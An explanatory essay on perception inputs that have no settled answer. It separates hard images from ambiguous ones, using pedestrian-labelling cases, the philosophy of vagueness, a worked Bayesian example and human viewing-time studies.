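# Ambiguous and Hard Perceptual Inputs: When a Perception Question Has No Settled Answer

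## What it means for a perceptual question to have an answer

Machine perception is the use of software to work out the state of the physical world from sensor data, such as camera images and radar returns. Cars use it to find pedestrians, and medical researchers use it to sort photographs of skin lesions. Most of these systems learn from thousands of images that people have labeled with what each one shows. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then test the model on labeled images kept out of training and count each disagreement with the human label as an error.

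This way of counting assumes that every image has one correct answer and that the labellers found it. Labellers do miss things. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowds of annotators recheck four widely used image collections. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, expert reviewers estimated that the original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects, though some of those objects lay in areas that KITTI's makers had marked as "don't care". A missing label is a mistake that someone can check and correct. But the researchers also gave their annotators a "can't solve" option for a different problem, objects that were ambiguous or unrecognisable. For some images, more careful labelling would not help, because nothing in the image or the instructions picks out one answer as correct.

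### From the scene to the score

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes perception as a triangle whose corners are the real world, the sensory data and the concept, meaning a definition of the thing that the system should find. Testing adds a human answer, a model's answer and a rule for comparing them, which makes a chain of six links.

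1. The state of the world: what is physically there. A woman in a dark coat is walking in the road, a hundred metres ahead of a car.
2. The sensor input: what the camera or radar records of her. In the image she might be 35 pixels tall.
3. The category definition: the rule for what belongs under a label. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as "a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider".
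4. The reference label: the answer against which testers score the system's output, often called ground truth. Here it would be a box around the woman with the word "pedestrian" attached.
5. The model's output: typically a box of its own, with a category and a number for the model's confidence.
6. The score: what the comparison adds to the tally. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, accept a detection if the area that the two boxes share is more than half of the area that they cover together. A reference box without a matching detection is a miss, and a detection without a matching reference box is a false positive.

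Benchmark makers can also mark part of an image as an ignore region, where they count neither hits nor misses. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) include among these regions places where the annotator cannot tell whether a person is present.

Only two links in the chain can leave the answer itself open. The sensor input may lack the fact that would settle the question, and the category definition may not cover the case. An object in the road is there whether or not a camera detects it. Later in the chain, a labeller or a model can give the wrong answer and a scoring rule can count an answer strangely, but a right answer may still exist in each case. If an earlier link leaves the answer open, it stays open for the labels, outputs and scores that follow.

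That inheritance makes the source of a disagreement hard to trace. Czarnecki and Salay list seven places where uncertainty enters, and disagreement among labellers can come from several of them at once, such as a concept that people interpret differently, a pedestrian who is too far away or too well hidden, a sensor with too little resolution, or an accidental labelling error. When two people give different labels, we can tell that something went wrong or was unclear, but not where.

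### A poster, a van and a figure at dusk

In the first of three street scenes, a bus drives past in good daylight with a life-sized photograph of a man in an advertisement along its side. The camera image is sharp, and anyone who looks at it can see that the man is a photograph.

In another image, a van is parked at the kerb, and a dark shape sticks out slightly beyond its rear bumper. The shape could be the back of someone bending down or a rubbish bag. There is only one frame, and the visible strip is consistent with both.

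The last scene shows the woman in the dark coat again, now in dim evening light. A hurried viewer takes her for a post, but everyone who enlarges the image and looks for a few seconds makes out a head and two legs.

There is a fact of the matter about both the poster and the van. Nobody is standing at the side of the bus, and whatever is behind the van either is a person or isn't. A passer-by on the pavement could report both facts. The labelling question may still have no settled answer, because the definition may not determine the label for the poster and the image may not determine it for the van.

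The image of the poster on the bus is good enough to show that there is no body there that the car could hit. Whether the label *person* belongs on that part of the image depends on what the label is for. If annotators are told only to mark every person in the picture, one may box the man in the advertisement and another may leave him out, and a sharper photograph would not resolve their disagreement. Benchmark makers have written conflicting rules for this case. Zhang and colleagues treat posters as ignore regions, while Braun and colleagues count a detection on a poster as a false positive. Adopting either rule settles how to treat the poster, even though the scene is unchanged.

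In the van example, a more exact definition of a pedestrian would not help, because the image does not contain enough information. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) show a similar street photograph, in which a figure is so poorly visible that nobody can say with certainty whether it is a person. They point out that other data, such as a sequence of frames that follows the figure, might have resolved the question, but that public datasets usually lack such data. So a question that can't be answered from one frame may be answerable from a longer sequence.

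"No fact of the matter" is therefore always shorthand for saying that nothing fixes one answer to this question, given this body of evidence. Philosophers who study vagueness make a related distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry. In a relative borderline case, the question has an answer but our means of finding it are incomplete. For example, people may not be able to tell by looking whether a boy counts as obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index. In an absolute borderline case, the question itself is incomplete, so no method of inquiry could settle it. The van is a relative borderline case, while the poster comes close to an absolute one if the instruction is loose enough.

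The entry also warns that people who decide too soon that a question has no answer stop looking for one. "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds unanswerable, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends. The warning applies to road images as much as to philosophy.

### Determinate, hard and ambiguous inputs

A *determinate input* is one for which the evidence and the category definition together fix one correct answer. A *hard input* is a determinate input that people or models often get wrong. The woman at dusk is a hard input because the pixels are enough to identify her and the definition covers her, but a tired labeller or a weak detector will still miss her.

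An *ambiguous input* has no single fixed answer, which can happen for two reasons. With an *unsettled category*, the definition leaves open which label applies, even when the facts of the scene are fully known. With *missing evidence*, some fact about the world would settle the question, but the input does not reveal it. The poster under a loose instruction is an example of an unsettled category, and the shape behind the van is one of missing evidence.

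How hard an image is to recognise depends on the viewer, and it can also depend on viewing time. Benoni and Harari (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, studied minimal images, which viewers can recognise reliably but which become far harder to recognise after a tiny further cut in size or resolution. Their subjects recognised 18% of these images on average after 200 milliseconds of exposure and 45% after 500 milliseconds, and the rate kept rising beyond two seconds. The images were the same at every exposure, so the failures at 200 milliseconds cannot have been due to information missing from the images. *How hard are computer vision datasets* likewise measures an image's difficulty by how long it must be shown on a screen for people to name the object in it.

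The minimal images also show how close the two conditions can be, since a slightly smaller crop may not contain enough information to answer the question. Similarly, as a pedestrian walks away from a camera, the pixels eventually stop being sufficient, but at no exact distance. Distance and darkness alone do not determine whether the question has an answer. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) lists distant pedestrians and poor lighting among the common sources of disagreement between annotators. But it also reports a group of pedestrians less than 40 pixels tall whom the original labellers had overlooked, and on whom later annotators agreed at a rate above 0.8. The paper's heading for this group, "smaller but unambiguous", also fits the woman at dusk.

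A real image can be ambiguous both because the category is unsettled and because evidence is missing. In a labelling experiment reported in *The Confusion is Real* (2026), participants saw some images twice and gave a different label on 17% of the repeats. They attributed very few of these changes to mistakes, at most two in a hundred images. For one picture of a boy, 71% changed their answer. The proposed explanation is that nobody had defined the age at which a baby stops being a baby, and that the images were too poor for viewers to tell young boys from young girls. This is plausible, but changed answers are weaker evidence of ambiguity than they seem, because people also change their answers on images that are merely hard.

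The term "reference label" is preferable to "ground truth" because a label and a correct answer are different things. A determinate input can have a wrong reference label. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) reproduces examples from pedestrian datasets in which figures on posters and reflections on car bodywork are labeled as distant groups of people. An ambiguous input usually has a reference label too, since most annotation tools require one, and that label records someone's choice among equally open answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats every label as a measurement, a true value plus error, and splits the error into parts due to the item, the annotator's lasting habits and momentary lapses. This is a clear improvement on taking labels at face value, but the term for the item covers both ambiguity and difficulty,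 so it would not distinguish the van from the woman at dusk.

A *label distribution*, or soft label, records more than a single label does because it gives the share of independent annotators who chose each answer for an input. Penquitt and colleagues collect at least 11 answers per object. If eight of eleven annotators say "pedestrian" and three choose "can't solve", the soft label keeps the three answers that a majority vote would discard. The shares are estimates. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, give an example with 20 answers whose spread comes both from the annotators' real tendency to differ and from the chance of which 20 people answered. A split vote alone also isn't enough to tell whether people differed because the answer was open or because several of them looked too briefly.

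Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, a distinction that does not line up exactly with these definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the true relation between inputs and labels, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that relation. *JUCAL* (2026) explains both in about these terms, and adds that people can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by changing the problem, for instance by taking another measurement. A million more photographs of half-hidden shapes would not help a car detect what is behind this van, but a second camera across the street might. Researchers still dispute whether the two categories are cleanly separate, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the scheme too simplistic for machine learning.

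Hard and ambiguous inputs need different fixes. If a detector misses the woman at dusk, its developers need a better detector, because the answer was in the pixels. Calling her "ambiguous" would excuse a failure that could kill someone. If detectors disagree about the poster, somebody has to write a better question, since more training on the old one will only teach the model one labeller's habit. The shape behind the van calls for more evidence, such as another frame or another sensor, or for caution, which means the car slows down before anyone knows what the shape is. Training the detector to name the shape anyway would only produce a confident guess. Schwirten and colleagues ask whether a model should be penalized as heavily for missing a figure that nobody can identify as for missing a plainly visible pedestrian. A single miss rate penalizes both equally unless somebody has first sorted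 the inputs.

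## When the category itself is unsettled: posters, statues and people with bicycles

The label for the man in the bus advertisement is unsettled only because the instruction "mark every person" can be read in two ways. It could cover every region of the image that shows a person, or only people who are present at the scene, and he counts only under the first reading. If the instruction becomes "mark every person who is physically in the street", the label is settled, and a detector that still reports him as a pedestrian has made an error.

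Image-recognition software working from an ordinary camera made that error with a van that had pictures of cyclists on its back, taking them for real cyclists. Researchers at Cognata, which builds simulators for testing driving software, found the case, and a 2017 photograph of the van appears in MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors*. The software's output was correct as an answer to the depiction question, because that part of the image does show cyclists, but wrong as an answer to the presence question, because only the back of a van was there.

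A lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, would have settled the presence question. The back of the van would have registered as a flat panel, without the depth of a rider and bicycle. The depiction question needs a camera, because a plain white van of the same shape would give the same lidar measurements. Danny Atsmon, Cognata's chief executive, says in the same article that a lidar similarly cannot distinguish a red traffic signal from a green one.

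A later story suggests how a driver might experience this mistake, though the evidence is thin. According to a tweet reported in EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020), a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, kept stopping for an Australian radio presenter pictured on buses. The car had apparently mistaken him for a pedestrian about to step out from behind the bus. Nobody in the story had access to the car's computations, so this explanation is a guess. EFTM noted that Tesla relied on cameras, while Waymo and others used lidar.

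Statues are harder to categorize than posters because a bronze figure has a head, shoulders and depth, and a lidar would detect a human shape in exactly the right place. Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) describes driving systems as sorting the street into a few abstract categories, in which every human-shaped blob on the video counts as a pedestrian. A statue belongs in that category, but not in a stricter one limited to living people who might step into the road. A car should avoid hitting either one, but only the living person is a reason to slow down in case of a sudden movement. Under the stricter category, a street performer who stands motionless in bronze paint is a determinate input but a very hard one to classify.

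Labellers can nearly always tell from the pixels whether an image depicts a person, but they need more evidence to tell whether a person is present. When the bus is eighty metres away at dusk, nobody can tell a man printed on its side from a man standing in front of it. Restating the question to ask about presence is still usually worthwhile, because the instruction becomes clear and the remaining ambiguity comes only from missing evidence. Another second of video would show whether the man moves off with the bus.

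Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, measured how unsettled such questions are. They ran a contest in which participants searched a large image collection for labels that software had probably got wrong, which produced 10,668 pairs of an image and a proposed label. Nineteen paid raters judged whether each label applied or said they were unsure. For 8,326 of the pairs, fourteen different raters saw a machine's answer and judged whether it was correct, an indirect form of the same question. The researchers counted a pair as a clear yes or a clear no if at least 66% of the raters agreed, and as ambiguous otherwise.

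Between the direct and the indirect wording, 35.8% of the pairs changed category. Only 15 pairs went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse, and the most common change was from ambiguous to a clear yes. The wording can't explain all of these changes, because the raters were different people, only the group with the direct wording included Canadians, and some raters saw a machine's answer, which may have swayed them. With both sets of answers pooled, 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous, but the contestants had deliberately looked for difficult cases, so that share is not a good estimate for ordinary photographs.

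Of 2,781 pairs with the label "bird", 1,433 were ambiguous, compared with 67 of 877 for "chopsticks". Raters disagreed or were unsure about a painting of a bird, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. For one drawing, two thirds of the American raters accepted the label, most of the Canadians rejected it and every Indian rater was unsure. These groups were small, so the national pattern may mean little. The disagreement doesn't come from poor eyesight or bad photographs, since everyone can see that the roast chicken is a cooked chicken.

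In other pairs from the same group, raters could not tell whether some people in white coats were physicians, or whether a festive meal was a Thanksgiving dinner. Parrish and colleagues count both the white coats and the roast chicken as ambiguous, which is reasonable for measuring disagreement. But a better definition of "bird" would resolve the roast chicken case, while raters would need a caption to identify the physicians.

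### Pedestrian or rider

A woman waits on her bicycle at a red light with one foot on a pedal and the other on the road. Suppose a labelling guide defines a pedestrian as someone who is walking or standing and a rider as someone who is riding. A labeller could not tell from these definitions which label to give her, even with camera, lidar and radar data and ten minutes of video from the car behind her. One more sensor would have settled the case of the printed cyclists, but it can't settle this one because the disagreement is about what the words mean.

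Schwirten and colleagues explain that labelling guides usually count people who walk or stand as pedestrians, including someone pushing a bicycle. Because cyclists so often wait at lights, many guides add that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. This rule is short, and a labeller can often check it at a glance. It is a convention, though, so a cyclist who stops at a red light is labelled a pedestrian only because the guide says so.

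The rule does not settle every case. Schwirten and colleagues illustrate it with six street photographs, two of which are easy. One shows a foot plainly on the ground, and the other shows both feet on the vehicle. Labellers could disagree about the remaining four. One shows a rider who could also be a pedestrian pushing a bike. In another, nothing in the image reveals whether the person is on a vehicle, and in a third, nobody can tell whether the left foot touches the ground. In these three, the rule is clear but the image lacks the evidence needed to apply it. The last photograph is hard but not ambiguous, because the foot is on the ground but barely visible.

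The rule also gives some people a clear label that few developers would want. A child on a kick scooter puts a foot down at every push, so a labeller working frame by frame would have to keep switching between pedestrian and rider. The woman at the lights is a pedestrian until the signal changes, and then she leaves at the speed of a bicycle. Software that expected her to walk would be wrong about where she is two seconds later. Sorting people by their feet in a single frame does little for a car that has to predict what they will do next. Cycling UK, a cyclists' charity, quotes Carlos Ghosn, then the head of Nissan, telling journalists at a test drive in 2016 that cyclists confuse driverless cars because they sometimes behave like pedestrians.

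Schwirten and colleagues think a longer labelling guide would not fix all these problems. Adding a rule, for instance that a person whose legs are not both visible goes into one fixed class, settles some more pictures, but they argue that no finite set of rules will cover every imaginable case. A long guide also causes errors of its own, because at some point labellers can no longer remember all the rules while they work.

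The claim about finite guides is too strong as it stands. "Anyone who is not plainly on foot is a rider" is a finite guide that covers everyone. But it gives arbitrary answers in cases that nobody thought about, such as classing a man in a wheelchair as a rider, and labellers would soon disagree about "plainly". So the argument only rules out guides that are both complete and sensible, which is the kind people want. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann made the point more generally in 1945, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "Every description stretches, as it were, into a horizon of open possibilities".

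Schwirten and colleagues offer no measurements for the claim about length, though anyone who has worked from a long manual will find it believable. They advise writing simple rules for the most important edge cases, then looking at the pictures on which labellers still disagree. If the right label seems obvious to the person checking, better instructions may help. Otherwise, some disagreement will remain however good the instructions are.

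### Classes that overlap, and classes that are missing

The same problem occurs in image classification, where a system gives one label to a whole picture. *Phantom of Benchmark Dataset*, by Chung, Park and colleagues, gives the example of frogs and tadpoles in ImageNet, a large and widely used collection of labelled photographs. A tadpole that has grown its first legs is still a tadpole under one definition, but a frog under another that requires only one leg. The researchers avoided choosing between the definitions by counting four-legged animals as frogs and legless ones as tadpoles, and setting the rest aside as ambiguous.

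They also worked with photographs from a car-sharing company that wanted to separate damaged cars from normal ones. The difficulty here is one of degree, since labellers can disagree about whether a faint scratch counts as damage. The training images included 5,552 borderline cases, cars with light damage, which was more than the 4,757 clear cases of both classes combined.

I would argue that another of their examples differs from the tadpoles, though they treat the two alike. They trained a classifier to tell pandas from raccoons and used red pandas, which look a bit like both, as the ambiguous images. With clear images alone, the classifier was right 94.8% of the time. When they added all the red pandas to the training set, under one label or the other or split between the two, accuracy on clear images fell to between 56% and 68%. But a red panda is a separate kind of animal with its own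 ImageNet class, so the labels they added were false. Accuracy in the frog experiment fell much less, from 85% to between 76% and 84%, on a test set of only 100 images.

Unsettled categories can need different repairs. For legged tadpoles and scratched cars, someone has to decide where one category ends and the next begins. For red pandas, the list of labels needs another option. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a screen and a coffee mug needs neither repair, but a test that accepts one label per picture will mark two of the three correct answers as errors. "What is in this picture?" suits only pictures with one thing to name. As with the poster, the solution is to ask a better question, such as "Is there a mug in this picture?", which has a clear answer.

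### Whether a borderline case has a hidden answer

Philosophers separate ambiguity from vagueness, and they use "ambiguous" more narrowly than it is used in "ambiguous input". A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings, as "child" can mean someone's offspring or a young person. It is vague if a single meaning has borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen by intending it, since that would be a new rule for a special purpose.

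This explains why the poster case is so easy to settle. "Person" on a labelling sheet can mean a depicted person or one who is present, and its author only has to say which. The tadpole with legs is a vague case, and so is the cyclist at the lights, at least as long as "riding" has its everyday meaning. For these cases, the author has to make up a cutoff.

The sorites paradox is an old puzzle about vagueness. Suppose someone films a tadpole until it becomes a frog and keeps one frame for every minute. The first frame shows a tadpole. If any frame shows a tadpole, the next one surely does too, because a tadpole doesn't turn into a frog in a minute. It follows that the last frame shows a tadpole, but it plainly shows a frog. The paradox takes its name from the Greek word for a heap, because the traditional version removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia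 of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, logicians once thought vagueness lay outside their subject and so did not threaten it. Interest in vagueness has grown greatly since the decline of the idea that philosophy should work in an ideal language.

The obvious claim to reject is that every tadpole frame is followed by another. But in ordinary logic, rejecting it means accepting that there is a last tadpole frame, and that the frame a minute later doesn't show a tadpole. Philosophers disagree about how to respond.

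Some philosophers argue that speakers have never decided whether a tadpole with legs is a frog, so the meaning of the word leaves the case open. Supervaluationists, who have developed this idea most fully, consider all the acceptable ways of sharpening a word and count a statement as true if it is true on every one of them. "This is a frog", said of a tadpole with two legs, has no truth value, because it is true on some sharpenings and false on others. "This is a frog or it is not a frog" is true on all of them, so the laws of logic still hold. Supervaluationists also assert that there is a last tadpole frame, since every sharpening has one, but say they don't mean that there is a sharp boundary, which critics find evasive.

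The epistemic view, which Timothy Williamson defended in a 1994 book, holds that there is a last tadpole frame but nobody can know which one it is. According to the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, he explains this with a margin for error. If someone knows that a frame shows a tadpole, then the next frame must show one too, since otherwise the person was right only by luck. So nobody can know that the last tadpole frame shows a tadpole. Where the boundary falls depends on how a great many people use the word, and Williamson compares it to the weather far ahead, which is too sensitive to small causes for anyone to predict.

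Many philosophers think it would take a miracle for a rough word like "red" to have an exact boundary. Hartry Field adds that a rational man cannot fear that he has just passed the threshold of being old, which would be odd if there were such a threshold. Epistemicists reply that their critics overstate how much people's decisions determine what words mean, and that if nothing makes a statement true, it is false.

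The reply is less convincing for labelling guides than for ordinary English. Perhaps a few hundred people use "rider" in the sense of one company's guide, and it is hard to see how their habits could fix a hidden boundary that settles the label for every cyclist at every traffic light. If labels are false by default, the woman with one foot down might be neither a pedestrian nor a rider. An epistemicist could accept that, but it wouldn't help a developer whose software must put her in one class or the other.

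The two views differ over what makes a label wrong. If the meanings of the words don't settle what the legged tadpole is, "frog" and "tadpole" are both acceptable, and a label is wrong only if no reasonable way of making the words precise would make it correct, as with "bicycle". On the epistemic view, exactly one of "frog" and "not a frog" is correct, so if two labellers disagree about which, one of them is mistaken, and no checking will ever show who.

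The choice between these views makes little difference to someone running a test. On the indecision view, the system has made no error. On the epistemic view, it may have made one, but the tester has no evidence of it and would be guessing. Roy Sorensen, the encyclopedia's author, makes the general point that learning a case is borderline should lower one's confidence, and that refusing to lower it is dogmatism. On either view, the tester should not mark the system wrong for disagreeing with the reference label on a borderline image, or right for agreeing with it.

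The tester can instead ask, "Should this woman count as a pedestrian for the purposes of this test?" In a discussion of vague laws, Hrafn Asgeirsson separates the descriptive question "Is this drunk driving?" from the normative question "Should this be counted as drunk driving?" In a borderline case, a judge is no better placed than anyone else to answer the descriptive question, but people who know what the legislators were trying to achieve may well be better at answering the normative one. Similarly, an engineer who knows what the car does with the answer can help decide whether to count the woman as a pedestrian, and might reasonably decide that how she is about to move matters more than her left foot.

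Such decisions can't be true or false, but Sorensen suggests judging them by whether they are simple, respect the clear cases, and are fruitful. The one-foot rule is simple and, apart from the child on the scooter, respects the clear cases reasonably well, but its fruitfulness for a car is doubtful. Adopting such a rule also changes the question, so a detector trained under the old instructions has not become worse at its old task just because a new guide contradicts it.

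Forcing labellers to answer without giving them a rule is worse. Judges must decide borderline cases and cannot answer "I don't know", and Sorensen remarks that irrelevant things, such as the order of the cases or what the judge had for lunch, then affect the verdict. An annotation tool with no "can't tell" button puts labellers in a similar position.

There is some evidence that order affects perception too. The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that people judging a series of colours from blue to green would switch to "green" at some point and then, on going back, keep saying "green" for some patches they had just called blue. An experiment she ran with two psychologists confirmed this. If the same holds for tadpoles, the label on a middle frame depends partly on whether the labeller watched the film forwards or backwards, and a test that treats that label as the truth can mark a system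 wrong because of the direction in which the labeller watched.

Setting the borderline pictures aside still leaves some vagueness, because "borderline" has borderline cases too. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, though some deny that it exists. A labeller sorting pictures into frogs, tadpoles and doubtful animals will eventually find a picture of a tadpole with a small bump where a leg may be starting, and be unsure whether it belongs with the tadpoles or the doubtful animals.

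## When the evidence is missing, and when it is only hard to read

Every frame of the tadpole film is sharp, and the only thing missing is a decision about when a tadpole becomes a frog. For the dark shape behind the parked van, the category is well defined, but only a strip of the shape is visible.

A viewer can learn a little from that strip. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines what someone knew before looking with what the picture adds, so it can show how much anyone can conclude from a single frame. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the steps.

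Suppose that in streets like this one, people account for one in five of the shapes that stick out from behind parked vans, and rubbish bags, boxes and bins account for the rest. The *prior* probability of a person, before anyone looks closely at the shape, is then 20%. The strip itself is dark and slightly curved, and it stops at about hip height. Suppose that 12% of the people behind vans would show a strip like that, and 3% of the objects would. These two percentages are the *likelihoods*. Out of 1,000 such vans, 200 have a person behind them, and 24 of those people show this kind of strip. The other 800 have an object behind them, and 24 of those objects show it too. So 48 vans look like the one in the frame, and half of them have a person behind them. As a formula, the *posterior* probability, which takes the strip into account, is

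P(person | strip) = (0.12 × 0.20) / (0.12 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80) = 0.024 / 0.048 = 0.5

The strip raised the probability from 20% to 50%, but no viewer can learn more than that from this frame. A woman who knows all these numbers exactly and studies the frame for an hour will still be right about only half of such vans, whether she always answers "person" or never does. A colleague who glances at the strip and feels 90% sure is overconfident, because he has seen nothing that she missed. Checking a few dozen such vans would be enough to show this.

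She could do better only by knowing something that isn't in the frame. If it is collection day and the pavements are full of rubbish bags, the prior might be 5%, and the same strip then gives a posterior of about 17%. What the viewer knows about the street is part of the evidence, so two careful people can reasonably disagree about the same picture if one of them lives there and the other doesn't.

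A second frame, taken half a second later, might show that the edge of the shape has moved outward by a hand's width. The 50% from the first frame is now the prior. If people behind vans move that much in 40% of half-seconds, and bags in a gust of wind do so in 2%, the same calculation puts the probability of a person at 0.20 / 0.21, or about 95%. If the edge has not moved, the likelihoods are 60% and 98%, and the probability of a person falls only to 38%, because people often stand still.

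| Evidence so far | How many times likelier if a person is there | Probability of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a shape sticks out | – | 20% |
| First frame | 4 | 50% |
| Second frame, edge has moved | 20 | 95% |
| Second frame, edge has not moved | 0.61 | 38% |

Before the second frame arrives, the chance of seeing movement is 21%. The average of 95% and 38%, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes, is 50% again. So another frame is worth having, but nobody can tell in advance which way it will move the answer.

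The second frame also has to be new evidence. A camera that takes thirty frames a second records ten almost identical pictures in a third of a second. Software that treated each one as a separate half-second of stillness would push the probability of a person below 1%, although the pictures after the first added almost no information.

The woman in the dark coat at dusk is a different case. Suppose one person in 100 at that distance would produce pixels like hers, with a head and two legs in the right places, but only one post in 100,000 would. With the same 20% prior, the posterior probability that she is a person is 99.6%. A hurried viewer who puts it at 40% is less confident than the pixels justify. An input is hard when the correct posterior is close to 0 or 1 but people or models fail to reach it, whereas missing evidence leaves the correct posterior itself in the middle. Somebody has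 to choose the threshold for "close", and the maker of a car's brakes should choose a stricter one than the maker of a photo album.

### Frames from videos whose event is known

Nobody has measured the real likelihoods for strips behind vans. To study missing evidence, researchers need inputs whose true answer they know from another source, such as the video a frame came from. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (Sanders, Kriz and colleagues, 2022) introduces SQUID-E, a collection of 12,000 images from YouTube videos of twenty kinds of event, such as weddings, parades and hurricanes. The images are six varied frames from each of 100 videos per kind. Each frame is labelled with its video's event, even if it shows only a car park. The researchers chose video over still photographs because people tend to publish photographs that show their subject clearly,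 so ordinary image collections contain few pictures in which the part that identifies the event is out of view.

Paid annotators looked at 1,800 frames from six of the event types and rated their confidence, from 0% to 100%, that each frame came from a video of a named event. A rating of 100% meant that the visible contents could not reasonably belong to any other event, and 50% meant that a similar event was just as likely, as when a frame could equally come from a birthday party or a wedding. In effect, the annotators were asked for a posterior probability. Each frame got six ratings. The average rating reached 95% for only 16% of the frames in one version of the task and 19% in another, which mixed in frames from a similar kind of event.

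The correlation between different people's rankings of the frames was 0.67, where 1 would mean that they put the frames in the same order. Five annotators rated 60 of their frames again five months later, and the correlation with their earlier ratings was 0.79. Some of the disagreement between people therefore comes from each person's own inconsistency over time. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from where people look in a picture, what they know, and how they turn a feeling into a percentage. One of their examples is a frame from the wedding of Princess Ayako of Japan, where someone who had seen the news coverage would be far surer of the answer than someone who had not.

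The researchers then trained an image classifier on clear photographs of birthday parties, weddings, parades and protests. It correctly classified 93% of similar photographs but only 61% of the SQUID-E frames. Its accuracy was 75% on frames that people had rated 80% to 100%, 53% on those rated 40% to 60%, and 34% on those rated below 20%. Picking one of the four events at random would give 25%. A second classifier, trained on SQUID-E frames, reached 70% on SQUID-E but only 71% on the clear photographs. Three existing models that had to choose among 504 verbs did worse. On parades and protests, their first choice was right for 52% to 59% of the frames rated 80% to 100% and for at most 2% of those rated below 20%.

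Some of that decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect system would be wrong about half the time on a frame that supports no more than 50% confidence in any one answer. The human ratings help identify the avoidable errors. The classifier trained on clear photographs missed a quarter of the frames that people rated above 80%, where the evidence was mostly present. The ratings are only a rough stand-in for correct posteriors, since each frame has just six, all from people in the United States.

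Ratings in the lowest band are also easy to misread, because viewers who answer 5% are less unsure than viewers who answer 50%. Suppose a frame from a wedding video shows only a car park, and viewers put the chance of a wedding at 5%. If they are well calibrated, about one in twenty of the frames they rate this way will come from a wedding, as this one does. The label "wedding" is correct, but the frame alone does not settle the question, so the viewers' 5% is right as well. A test that scored "probably not a wedding" as an error would penalize viewers who had weighed the evidence properly.

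High accuracy doesn't make a frame's answer determinate either. The classifier trained on SQUID-E got 51% of the lowest band right, even though people had judged the named event unlikely in those frames. Sanders and colleagues suspect this is partly because the classifier had only four answers to choose from, while the annotators had to consider every kind of event a video might show.

Researchers can also remove evidence deliberately. Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, began with pictures and questions that the pictures answered. Software cut out the object each question was about and filled the hole with plausible background, so that the picture no longer answered the question. The researchers classify the resulting uncertainty as epistemic, though others would call it aleatoric. When one of them checked about 6,000 test items, roughly 1,200 had to be discarded.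 This method can fail, for instance, by leaving enough of the object for a viewer to still answer the question.

### Images that people recognise if they have time

The second frame helps with the van because it adds new information. For the woman at dusk, the viewer only needs to look longer at the same image. Researchers have measured how difficult an image is by how long people need to look at it. An early attempt, *How hard can it be?* (2017), timed people as they decided whether each of 11,540 photographs contained a given kind of object.

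In *How hard are computer vision datasets*, from 2023, David Mayo and colleagues at MIT controlled the viewing time instead. They used 4,771 photographs of household objects, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a test set of pictures people took in their own homes. Each picture appeared for between 17 milliseconds and ten seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern to interrupt further visual processing. The viewer then picked one of 50 object names without a time limit. In total, 2,647 online workers gave 200,382 answers. The researchers defined an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest exposure at which at least half of its viewers named the object correctly.

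Twelve people also did the task in a laboratory with 200 of the images, and they were almost always right when they had ten seconds to look. The online workers were about ten points worse, probably because they were distracted or careless. Nearly all of those 200 images therefore contained enough information to identify the object, including ones that most people missed in a brief flash. The images that took longer to recognize tended to show odd examples of their kind, or objects that were badly lit, partly hidden or blurred. Being partly hidden is therefore not enough to make an object ambiguous. A chair with one leg behind a curtain can still be recognized if one looks for long enough, but the shape behind the van can't be identified however long one looks.

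Most image classifiers of the time were far less accurate on the slow images than on the quick ones, while the accuracy of people in the laboratory hardly dropped. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures with their captions, came closest to the human pattern. Nearly 90% of the benchmark scores came from images that people found easy, so a high overall score was little evidence that a model did well on the slow ones.

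Viewers had to pick one of the 50 names and guess if they were unsure, so they could not report that a picture showed too little. If viewers succeed given more time, the image has enough evidence to settle the answer. If they still fail after ten seconds, the cause could be a very hard image, a lack of evidence, a wrong label or an inattentive viewer. The researchers did drop 229 images, some for wrong labels or bad crops. They had also cropped every picture around its object, which made the task easier than finding a pedestrian in a busy street.

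Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and the best ones now fail on easy pictures only some of the time. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy, covering 20 kinds of basic skill, from simple arithmetic to counting objects in a photograph. One question with a picture asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each seed question had to be simple, solvable without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to miss it at least once in four tries.

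The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

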